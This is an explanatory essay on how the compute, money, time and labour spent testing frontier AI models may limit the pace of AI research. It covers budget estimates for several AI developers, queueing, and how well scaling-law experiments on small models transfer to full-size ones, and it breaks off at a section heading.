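# How the cost of evaluating frontier AI systems limits the pace of AI research

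## Two kinds of test and the argument that their cost sets the pace

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models improve them largely by trial and error. A team changes the training data, the network's design or the training method, then checks whether the result is better. Evaluation means any procedure that measures what a model, or a change to a model, does. Every evaluation takes computing power, money, time and skilled labour, and evaluating frontier models can take a lot of them. Some researchers think this cost already sets the speed of AI research, or soon will. Others think developers can avoid most of it.

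### How a developer makes a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into an output by arithmetic. Training begins with pretraining. For a language model, the developer runs trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the network. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next token a little better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

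Post-training comes next. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is more training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can score answers by checking them. Engineers then often put the model inside a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner.

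To compare the size of training runs, researchers count FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication). The usual estimate, which also appears in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × T

where N is the number of parameters active for each token and T is the number of tokens. Roughly two operations per parameter go on running a token through the network, and four on working out how to adjust the parameters. Take SmolLM3, the small open model at the centre of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025); Hugging Face is a company that hosts and trains open models. With 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens, SmolLM3 comes out at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Reinforcement learning needs a longer sum, because the model first has to write the answers it will learn from, usually several for each prompt.

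For experiments, a handier unit is the GPU-hour, which is one hour of work by one AI chip and can be converted to money at a rental price. The 6.9-billion-parameter research model in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) took about 20,000 GPU-hours from start to finish, or $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. GPU-hours don't measure how long the work took, though, because that also depends on how many chips ran at once. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), one model took 790 GPU-hours, or 9.9 hours on 80 chips. A larger one took 6,300 GPU-hours, or 40 hours on 160 chips, so it needed eight times the computing but took only four times as long.

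Developers test a model throughout its development. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that engineers at Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluate intermediate versions during pretraining so that they can adjust the settings mid-run. In post-training, developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets its specification. They then test its capability and safety before release. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

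### Experiments, and evaluations of finished models

An experiment is a run that a team makes to learn whether a change to the recipe helps, and what it produces never reaches users. An evaluation of a finished model tests what that model can do or whether it is safe to release. The evaluators may not work for the developer.

Hugging Face's work on SmolLM3 shows what an experiment looks like. Its engineers tested most design choices on a 1-billion-parameter model and 45 billion tokens of text. They changed one thing, trained the small model again, and compared it with the unchanged version. (They call these runs ablations. Strictly, an ablation removes or switches off one part of a system to see how much it contributed, but practitioners use the word for almost any test of a single change.)

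Training the small model is not enough to show whether the change helped. The run produces a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, but a lower loss may not mean the model is more capable. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia gives a lower loss than training on web pages because Wikipedia is easier to predict. So the engineers also test each small model on a set of benchmarks. Because each experiment includes an evaluation, anything that makes evaluation more expensive or slower does the same to experiments.

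It doesn't usually work the other way round. An outside tester who examines a finished model trains nothing. (There are exceptions. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) includes the case of MLE-Bench, an OpenAI benchmark in which the agent under test has to train models for 75 data-science competitions, so that one pass takes 1,800 GPU-hours.)

A slow experiment delays the next idea, while a slow evaluation of a finished model either delays its release or leaves testers without enough time to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that its evaluations are getting longer and more expensive while fast release cycles leave less time to run them. In response, AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that ends a test once the result is precise or stable enough.

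### What one verdict costs

Testing has four costs: computing power, money, elapsed time and skilled labour. For computing power and money, the bill for one change is

cost of judging one change = number of runs × (training cost per run + evaluation cost per run)

The argument adds up costs, and the disagreements are all about how large each cost is. Hugging Face's standard small run uses eight H100 chips for about a day and a half, which is roughly 300 GPU-hours, or $750 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. A comparison needs at least two runs, one with the change and one without. If the team does each run three times with different seeds (the seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run), the six runs cost $4,500, before any benchmarks. Six runs of the model in *Alignment Pretraining* would cost $210,000. When a single system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, doing the full run six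 times to judge one change is not feasible.

Which term inside the brackets matters more depends on the change. In *It's All Training* (2026), a project that generated a synthetic training corpus and trained models on it, evaluation took 71 of 16,044 GPU-hours. The fine-tuning project in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) spent roughly 500 GPU-hours on 427 evaluations and 640 on 35 training runs. Neither project is near the frontier, but the difference between them makes sense. When the starting model already exists and the extra training takes about an hour, a dozen evaluations per variant use nearly as much compute as making the variant. A change to a scaffold needs no training, so all the compute goes to evaluation.

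Outsiders can rarely fill in the formula from published totals. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists GPU-hours that add up to about 53,000 for the released model, excluding tests, discarded runs, retries and ablations. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face also published the compute used for ablations and debugging, which was more than half as much as the main run used.

GPU-hour totals don't include labour. Somebody has to decide which change is worth testing, write the code and make sure the measurement works. Hugging Face tells teams to reproduce other models' published scores before they trust their own benchmark set-up, and to read a few of the model's answers by hand. In its experience, teams that skip these checks end up spending days looking for the cause of a drop in performance, only to find that it came from an unrelated software update.

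### What one verdict takes in time

Elapsed time has its own sum:

elapsed time = design + queue + training + evaluation + analysis

It is easy to overlook the time jobs spend waiting in a queue. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) followed a university research cluster of 319 GPUs for ten days in autumn 2024. The median job that asked for one GPU waited nearly two hours, and the median job that asked for several waited two days. Chemists used far more of the cluster than computer scientists did, so these figures can't be used to estimate queues inside an AI company. Jobs waited this long even though the cluster used only 29% of its GPU computing capacity. Usage was low partly because the scheduler had to plan around users' bad guesses about how long their jobs would run.

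Tests that use very little GPU time can still keep people waiting, as they did at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In one of its two clusters, over six months of 2023, evaluation made up 92.9% of jobs but only 0.8% of GPU time. Evaluation jobs still waited the longest, because the laboratory reserved most of its GPUs for pretraining and ran evaluations on the rest. Once started, a job on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, spent about half its time loading the model, preparing data and checking the programs the model had written, none of which kept the GPU busy. The engineers later reorganised the scheduling and finished batches of evaluations up to 1.8 times faster.

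More chips help with some of this. A developer can spread one training run over more of them, up to a point, and can run many experiments side by side. Each extra parallel experiment adds to the bill and to the number of results per week, but it doesn't make any one result arrive sooner. Hugging Face ran its ablations on 192 GPUs, enough for 24 of its small runs at once, so the team could have 24 results after a day and a half. But Hugging Face recommends adding each change that helps to the baseline, so that the next change has to beat the new baseline. Tests done this way have to run one after another, so ten changes take about 15 days of training, plus time for design, evaluation and analysis in each round. Spare GPUs don't shorten the training time unless the team can split each run further.

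Evaluation may come to take up much more of the total. At a panel during the International Conference on Machine Learning, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown predicted that models would soon be able to work for weeks or indefinitely, so evaluating a model could eventually take longer than training it, The Information reported. Testers could limit evaluation time by capping how long a model gets for each task, but AISI has found that evaluations with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what frontier agents can do.

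### The argument

To get from the cost of a verdict to the pace of research, divide a developer's research budget by the price of a verdict. The economic model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes a version of this for experiments near frontier size:

E = x × (research compute ÷ compute for training the frontier model)

E is the number of such experiments a developer can run. The factor x, which is at least 1, measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000, and a developer with enough research compute for three full-size runs can run 3,000 experiments. If frontier training runs grow as fast as research compute does, E stays constant unless x increases, no matter how many chips the developer buys.

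The argument that the cost of testing sets the pace then has five premises.

1. Progress comes largely from trying changes and keeping those that work. Intuition is a poor guide: training on scientific papers ought to help a small model, for example, and Hugging Face notes that it can hurt. A series of major improvements that researchers derived from theory, and that worked the first time anybody trained them at full size, would refute this premise.

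2. Cheap tests often fail to show what a change does at full size. Practitioners report that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). The premise fails if small runs nearly always pick the same winner as full-size ones.

3. Parts interact, so researchers cannot judge them all alone. With ten optional changes there are already 1,024 combinations. If gains that a team measured one at a time reliably added up when it combined them, this would be false.

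4. A reliable verdict needs repetition. Chance affects both training and scoring, and Hugging Face dropped one benchmark from its ablations because the scores were too noisy. Evidence that a second or third run almost never reverses the first would count against the premise.

5. Extra thought or labour cannot fully replace the missing tests. What would refute it is a developer whose computing power stayed fixed while its researchers, human or AI, multiplied, and whose progress sped up in proportion and kept doing so.

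Therefore the cost of testing limits the pace of research.

Small runs that mislead, parts that interact and results that vary by chance each raise the cost of testing separately, so refuting one of these premises would lower the estimated cost of testing without defeating the argument. But the argument needs its premises about trial and about labour. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that questions the argument, gives the sceptic's case for both: "ML is empirical. You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Forethought replies that abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and make each one cheaper. It also points out that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the supply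 of chips, and that this did not slow algorithmic progress.

Evidence on the premise about labour is limited. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) modelled AI systems that help to improve AI and made a rough calculation from existing data. They found that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it is apparently getting stronger. A shortage of tests would produce that result, but so would AI systems that are not yet much use as researchers.

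## How much computing power goes into experiments

A developer can run only as many tests as its research budget allows after the final training runs, which produce its released models. AI companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing power, but outsiders can estimate how much the final runs used and subtract that from any totals that become public.

### OpenAI's budget in 2024

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024. Of that, $1.8 billion went to inference (running finished models, mostly for users) and about $5 billion went to research and development. Only about $500 million of the research and development spending paid for the final training runs of released models.

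The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw. These put training at $3 billion and research computing at $1 billion "amortized" over multiple years. Amortizing a cost spreads it over several years' accounts, so a charge of $1 billion in one year can represent a larger outlay. Epoch assumed the cost was spread over two years and counted $2 billion. It then merged training with research, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them. The final runs' share of research and development stays small under other assumptions. With four years instead of two, research and development would total $7 billion and the final runs would be about 7% of it. With no adjustment, the share would be about 12%.

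Epoch had to estimate the cost of the final runs. The largest item was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Epoch estimated that its final run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges gives roughly $480 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. The low ends of all three ranges give a cost of about $130 million, and the high ends give nearly $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch estimated the number of FLOP and converted it to dollars.

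So final runs' share of the budget could easily be a twentieth or a fifth instead of a tenth. A share of half is much harder to reach, since even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would be under a quarter of the $5 billion. The investor documents were also partly a forecast, because they were written before the last quarter of 2024, but they fit reasonably well with audited accounts that have since emerged. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on the accounts, which he says the Financial Times verified. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, they show $7.81 billion of research and development expenses for 2024. That figure isn't limited to computing, so it is consistent with Epoch's $5 billion.

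### MiniMax and Z.ai

One company in one year might be a fluke. In January 2026 two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares on the Hong Kong stock exchange and had to disclose what they spent on computing for research. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those amounts with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They converted FLOP to money with

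cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

where utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. A chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and a utilisation of 25% does about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP therefore needs about 1.1 million GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour.

MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over the year to September 2025, and 22.6% of it went to final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million over the year to June 2025, with 12.3% going to final runs. OpenAI's share, calculated the same way, was 9.6%.

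These percentages are imprecise. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%. That figure is too low, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo from the final runs but not from the research total. Z.ai's research figure covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware it owns, so its true share may be a little smaller.

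Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have larger shares than OpenAI. A follower can skip many of the failed experiments by reading what worked elsewhere or training on a leading model's output. MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the explanation is right, the companies that go first bear much of the cost of testing.

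### What the rest of the money buys

The other nine-tenths pays not only for experiments but also for synthetic data (training material that a model generates), basic research, and models that the company trains and never releases. Unreleased models are hard to classify, because a team that trains a large model, finds it disappointing and shelves it has in effect run a very expensive experiment, whatever the team intended.

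None of these estimates divides the remainder any further, but *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives some idea of the possible proportions. It projects that a leading company in 2027 would put 35% of its computing power into research experiments and 20% into synthetic data. The projection assumes very fast AI progress, and Dean says this part of it depends far more on that assumption than his estimates of chip supply do. If the projection is right, experiments would take a little under two-thirds of the computing power used for experiments and synthetic data combined.

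All these shares are shares of spending, which differ from shares of computation because experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. Jobs fail, engineers stop to debug, and chips sit idle between runs. If final runs get twice as many FLOP per dollar as experiments, then final runs that receive a tenth of the spending account for about 18% of the computation.

### Research budgets in 2025 and 2026

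OpenAI's spending on research computing grew to about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), which relied on projections that The Information reported. The audited accounts suggest this figure may be low. Jacobs reports that research and development expenses totaled $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, a major supplier of OpenAI's computing power.

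Only a total is available for 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in May that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on computing power that year, according to Anews' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026). That is roughly three times the 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also found that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and inference. An even split in 2026 would put about $25 billion into research, but nothing in the testimony supports that assumption. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Infrastruktur* notes that the $50 billion may include inference and payments to reserve capacity.

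Anthropic's figures are firmer because they come from the prospectus for its share sale. The company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Of the 2026 total, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. After allowing up to $640 million for free users, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives about 52%. These estimates combine final training runs with experiments, so they can't be used to check whether final runs take a tenth of Anthropic's research computing, as they did at OpenAI. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion, more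 than in the whole first half.

### Nine large tests or nine hundred small ones

Take a developer whose final runs use 10% of its research computing, treat those runs as one full-size run, and suppose that everything else goes to experiments. The number of experiments it can afford is

n = (1 − s) ÷ (s × f)

where s is the final runs' share and f is the size of each experiment as a fraction of the full run. With s at 10%, the rest of the budget pays for 9 repeats at full size, 90 experiments at a tenth of the size or 900 at a hundredth. (Size here means computing. By the 6 × N × T rule, a model with a tenth of the parameters and a tenth of the data costs a hundredth as much.)

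A run isn't a verdict, however: with three seeds a side, each comparison takes six. With OpenAI's $500 million as the price of the full-size run, the choice looks like this:

| Size of each experiment | Cost of one run | Runs the budget buys | Changes judged, at six runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | $500 million | 9 | 1 |
| One tenth | $50 million | 90 | 15 |
| One hundredth | $5 million | 900 | 150 |

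A sensible developer would split its budget across the rows. Spending it all on the top row would settle only one question in a year, and the answer would come after the release of the product it was meant to improve. Spending it all on the bottom row would settle 150 questions, but about models a hundredth of the size, and those answers are useful only if they also hold for full-size models. For the same money, the developer could run 600 experiments at a hundredth of full size (enough to judge 100 changes), 20 at a tenth (enough to check the best three) and one full-size rehearsal.

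All these counts are upper limits. If experiments get only the share of the compute left after final runs that Dean's proportions imply, the nine full-size repeats fall to fewer than six. Before that adjustment, the formula already gives fewer repeats for companies that spend a larger share on final runs, with about seven for Z.ai and between three and four for MiniMax.

### Why the budget runs out even as it grows

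A computing budget that triples every year allows more full-size experiments only if it grows faster than the computing power used for the final training run.

Whether OpenAI's budget has done so depends on which final runs one looks at. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total computing power quadrupled during 2025, while the fraction going to research fell from about three-quarters to about half. Research computing therefore grew something like 2.7 times. The world's largest training runs have been growing fivefold a year, and against that standard the number of full-size experiments OpenAI could afford nearly halved. However, the largest models haven't always been the best ones. Epoch noted in September 2025 that most leading models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the training compute of GPT-4, which works out at growth of no more than about 1.6 times a year.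 Measured against those models, OpenAI's supply of full-size experiments rose by around 70%. (This is a rough sum that sets year-end capacity beside whole-year spending, but the two answers are far enough apart to survive that.)

Yearly totals also don't show whether chips were available when researchers needed them. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024. If it stood near 200,000 in the middle of the year, the GPT-4.5 run occupied between a fifth and a half of it for months, and everyone else had to share the rest.

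Sharing produces queues, and queues grow faster than usage does. In the simplest mathematical model, with one machine and jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length, the average wait is

wait = average job length × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. A job like Hugging Face's small run, which takes a day and a half, waits another day and a half if the machine is busy half the time. At 90% the wait is nearly two weeks. Real clusters differ from this. A large one that runs many small jobs does better than the formula, while a job that needs thousands of chips to come free together can do worse. But the trade-off is general: a developer can have short queues only by paying for chips that often sit idle.

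Idle chips are hard to justify when customers would pay to use them. Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customer demand has consistently exceeded what it can supply. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.29 billion in revenue on $2.38 billion of serving costs, or about $6.80 for each dollar of computing spent on paying customers, up from $1.14 a year earlier. If a $750 test displaces customers at that average rate, the company forgoes about $5,100 of revenue. The true loss is probably smaller, since the next customer may be worth less than the average one and Anthropic can buy extra capacity at short notice, at a higher price. Even so, the same test has become several times more expensive in forgone revenue, which GPU-hour counts don't measure.

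### Scarcity or abundance

These numbers also support the opposite reading. A company that spends nine times as much on exploration as on its final runs doesn't seem short of computing power for experiments. Anthropic increased the share of computing power that it kept for training, research and internal use in the same year that selling it became so lucrative. The leading developers also haven't used up a fixed supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so with enough money it could bid for more.

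I would infer little from the size of the budget about whether experiments are scarce, because a developer may spend heavily on them when they are plentiful and cheap or when it badly needs more. Anthropic's decision does suggest that its managers expect an additional dollar of research spending to be worth a lot, as they would if experiments were scarce. But the company buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its allocation may partly reflect plans it made before demand took off.

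GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is better evidence that computing for experiments is scarce. Epoch thinks its final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, even though OpenAI's research budget had nearly doubled. New reinforcement learning methods gave large gains for little computing, but making them work on a bigger model would have taken a lot of testing. Epoch's explanation is that going further would have required either more experiments than OpenAI had the chips or time to run, or training data it didn't have. If experiments were the constraint, OpenAI's limited capacity to run them helped determine the size of a flagship model. But Epoch is reconstructing the decision from outside the company, and a lack of data or pressure from competitors could also explain it.

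A finer breakdown of spending would help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three measures for tracking AI developers. But a developer with too few experiments and one with more than it needs could report the same share, such as 90%. Other records could distinguish the two: how long approved experiments wait, how many good proposals teams drop for lack of chips, and how often the last experiments to get funding change a decision. The clearest evidence would come from a new data centre that suddenly doubled the chips available to the same researchers. If chips had been scarce, the researchers would find improvements noticeably faster in the following months. If they had already been running enough experiments, most of the new chips would go to repeats and experiments unlikely to succeed,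 and the rate of improvement would barely change.

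## Testing a change on a small model first

Developers do most of their testing on small models. How much this saves depends on how often the change that performs best on a small model also performs best at full size.

### Scaling laws

Hugging Face tested most of its design choices at one small size. A team that wants to know what happens further up trains a ladder, which is a series of models of increasing size built to the same recipe, and looks at how fast the loss falls. For language models the fall usually follows a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

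loss = floor + constant × C^(−exponent)

where C is the training compute. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since nothing can predict every next word. The constant sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and the exponent sets how steeply it drops. With an exponent of 0.10, ten times the compute removes about 21% of the gap between the loss and the floor. If both axes of a chart are logarithmic, that gap shrinks along a straight line, so a team can fit the line to its small models and extend it to the size it cares about.

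The formula has three unknown numbers, so the ladder needs at least three model sizes. The team fits a curve for each recipe and picks the one with the lower predicted loss at full size. Training models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute takes 111 units per recipe, about 1% of the compute for a full-size run of 10,000 units.

### Keeping the settings comparable

Every training run has hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers choose before it starts. The most important is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm moves the parameters after each batch. The best learning rate for a small model is often bad for a large one. A team that uses the same rate for every model size can therefore blame the recipe for poor results that the learning rate caused.

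*Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced muTransfer to deal with this. The method rescales each layer's starting parameter values and learning rate according to the layer's width, so that one training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount in a narrow model as in a wide one. With Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models, the learning rate of the inner layers halves when the width doubles. The settings that work best on the small model are then close to the best for the large one, so researchers don't have to tune the large one.

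Another way is to find the best settings at several small sizes and fit a curve to them. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, did this with 12 combinations of model size and data, then used the curve to choose settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They checked the method by running a full search at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best they found.

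Both methods still need a thorough search for good settings on the smallest models, and most teams probably don't search enough. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no scaling law. With 64, the law was clear but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. Good settings are much rarer for small models than for large ones. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

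Trying 256 combinations at each of Lourie and colleagues' four model sizes would take about a third of the compute of a single billion-parameter run. This estimate uses their conversion, in which one billion-parameter run takes as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million parameters, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. They think researchers have blamed small models for failures that came from poor tuning.

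### When the curves cross

Even with good tuning, the recipe that does better at small size may do worse at full size. Suppose recipe A's loss above the floor is 1.00 × C^(−0.10) and recipe B's is 1.05 × C^(−0.11), with C counted in multiples of the small test. B has a higher loss in the small test, but its loss falls slightly faster as C grows.

| Compute (C) | Recipe A | Recipe B | B compared with A |
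|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 5% worse |
| 10 | 0.794 | 0.815 | 3% worse |
| 100 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.3% worse |
| 10,000 | 0.398 | 0.381 | 4% better |

The curves cross where C^0.01 = 1.05, near C = 130. A team that compares the recipes once will choose A, even if the comparison uses a hundred times as much compute as the small test. At C = 10,000, A would need about 54% more compute to match B, which would add about $270 million to the cost of a $500 million run.

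A team can use a ladder to detect the crossing only if it measures the slopes very precisely. Suppose it tests both recipes at C = 1 and C = 10, and each measurement has a random error of about 1%. The typical error in the difference between the two slopes is then about 0.009, nearly as large as the 0.010 difference the team is looking for. Adding a third rung at C = 100 halves the error but takes nine times as much compute as the other two rungs together.

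Lourie and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they tried to settle an old question with small models. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, includes normalisation steps that keep its internal values in a manageable range. The original design normalised after each block (post-norm), and later ones normalise before it (pre-norm). The field took nearly three years to settle on pre-norm. Lourie and colleagues tried at least 128 combinations of settings for each design at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, using as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs. Pre-norm did better over the sizes they tested.

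Their extrapolation was less clear. When they fitted a separate floor for each design, post-norm appeared to overtake pre-norm at some larger size. When they assumed a common floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. Small models provide very little information about the floor because they are so far above it. Estimates from separate batches of 128 runs per size agreed closely near the data but gave very different floors. Lourie and colleagues chose pre-norm partly because it had been easier to tune throughout, which is sensible, but they already knew which design had won.

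### Choosing training data

The most direct test of small experiments comes from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 collections of training text, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They treated the billion-parameter models as full size. For any two collections, the winner was the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They then counted how often comparing the smaller models gave the same winner.

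Results from models with 150 million parameters identified the better option in about 80% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Each model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so by the 6 × N × T rule a run at 150 million parameters uses a little over 2% of the compute of a run at a billion. Testing at the smaller size is worthwhile if the team can check the most promising options at a larger one.

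Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several sizes. For the same compute, none led to better choices than ranking at one size. I find this surprising, because a ranking at one size can't predict a crossing, and the curves in *DataDecide* often crossed, though chance variation between runs makes real crossings hard to identify. Presumably the extrapolations introduced about as many mistakes as they prevented.

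The consequences of wrong choices are hard to estimate from the 80% figure, because it counts a wrong choice between two nearly equal collections the same as a serious mistake. The figure also covers only choices between two collections. Picking the best of 25 is harder, so a team would be wise to test several on a larger model.

The bigger limitation is that a model with a billion parameters is small. The largest runs in *DataDecide* each used about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and SmolLM3, itself a small model, used nearly 300 times that. Even so, *DataDecide* took about 820,000 H100-hours in total, or $2 million at $2.50 an hour. Repeating it with models like GPT-4.5 as the largest size would take 75 full-size runs, which at $500 million each would cost more than $37 billion. So nobody is likely to measure directly how often results from small models match those from frontier ones.

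### Reinforcement learning

Until recently, developers had no equivalent of a scaling law for reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. Their models practised on mathematics problems, and the score was the fraction of new problems of the same kind that the model solved. Since a score can't exceed 100%, they used an S-shaped curve that levels off:

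score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)^B)

M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. The same was true of a larger model's run when they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000.

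The curve is useful because a method that leads early may level off at a lower score. Raising the model's output limit from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed its progress at first but led to a better final result, and so did using larger batches. A team that stopped the runs early and compared scores would have made the wrong choice both times, but could have avoided this by estimating where each run would level off.

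But Khatri and colleagues predicted the later part of a run from its earlier part, and they leave predicting a large model's results from a small model's to future work. Their longest forecast covers less than a tripling of compute, whereas a test at a hundredth of full size has to cover a factor of a hundred. A single comparison used up to 16,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as Hugging Face's small pretraining run. They started with runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours because some of the options became unstable beyond that, which a shorter test would not have shown.

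### Changes to the model and the optimizer

Changes to the network's design have a poor record. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang et al., 2021) tested more than 40 published modifications of the transformer in one shared codebase. Most of the claimed gains disappeared or were no larger than the differences between random seeds. Many of the improvements had depended on details of the code or task in which their inventors first tried them. Size wasn't the main problem, since the paper's main model had only about 220 million parameters.

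Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) repeated this test with newer modifications and larger models in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained 19 variants and an unchanged baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and compared them on 12 benchmarks. Six variants scored better than the baseline by more than its usual variation between seeds, six scored worse, and seven showed no clear difference. Two of the improvements remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of variants tested.

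Zhao and colleagues then tested a selection of the variants at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm, one of the two surviving improvements, broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 with each of the three seeds they tried, which the smaller test hadn't predicted. The nine variants that finished training all stayed on the same side of the baseline, so the smaller test had correctly separated the helpful changes from the harmful ones. It didn't predict which improvements would help most. If anything, their order was slightly reversed, though this may only mean that the gains were too similar to rank.

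(All the variants used the baseline's learning rate and other shared settings, so some of the losers might have done better with their own. Given how much settings matter, I'd trust the large failures more than the small ones.)

Research on optimizers has separated the effect of tuning from that of model size. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training data, and the usual choice is AdamW, a version of Adam. Papers proposing replacements had claimed speed-ups of 1.4 to 2 times. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each optimizer separately. They defined the speed-up as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the alternative's loss, divided by the number the alternative used.

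Much of the claimed advantage came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many of the papers had used an old recipe for AdamW, and changing its learning rate alone made it up to twice as fast on a model with about 100 million parameters. None of the competing optimizers was more than 1.4 times faster than a well-tuned AdamW. Better experiments at the same small size would have revealed this.

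The rest of the shrinkage came as models grew. The speed-up from the best rivals fell to about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where it no longer improved benchmark scores. Wen and colleagues fitted scaling laws to AdamW and Muon, one of the strongest rivals. The curves cross, and at 7 billion parameters they predict a slightly higher loss for Muon. The researchers didn't train a model of that size to check. Kimi K2, a far larger model, was trained with a variant of Muon, which suggests that its developers expected some benefit at that size. Their choice doesn't prove the prediction wrong, but I wouldn't rely on a crossing based on 16 small runs.

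The best optimizer depended on the amount of data too. Muon was best with up to about 80 tokens per parameter, but others overtook it at 160. The ranking also changed during a single run, as the learning rate fell towards the end. So a team can't safely save money by training on less data or stopping early.

### Gains that grow with size

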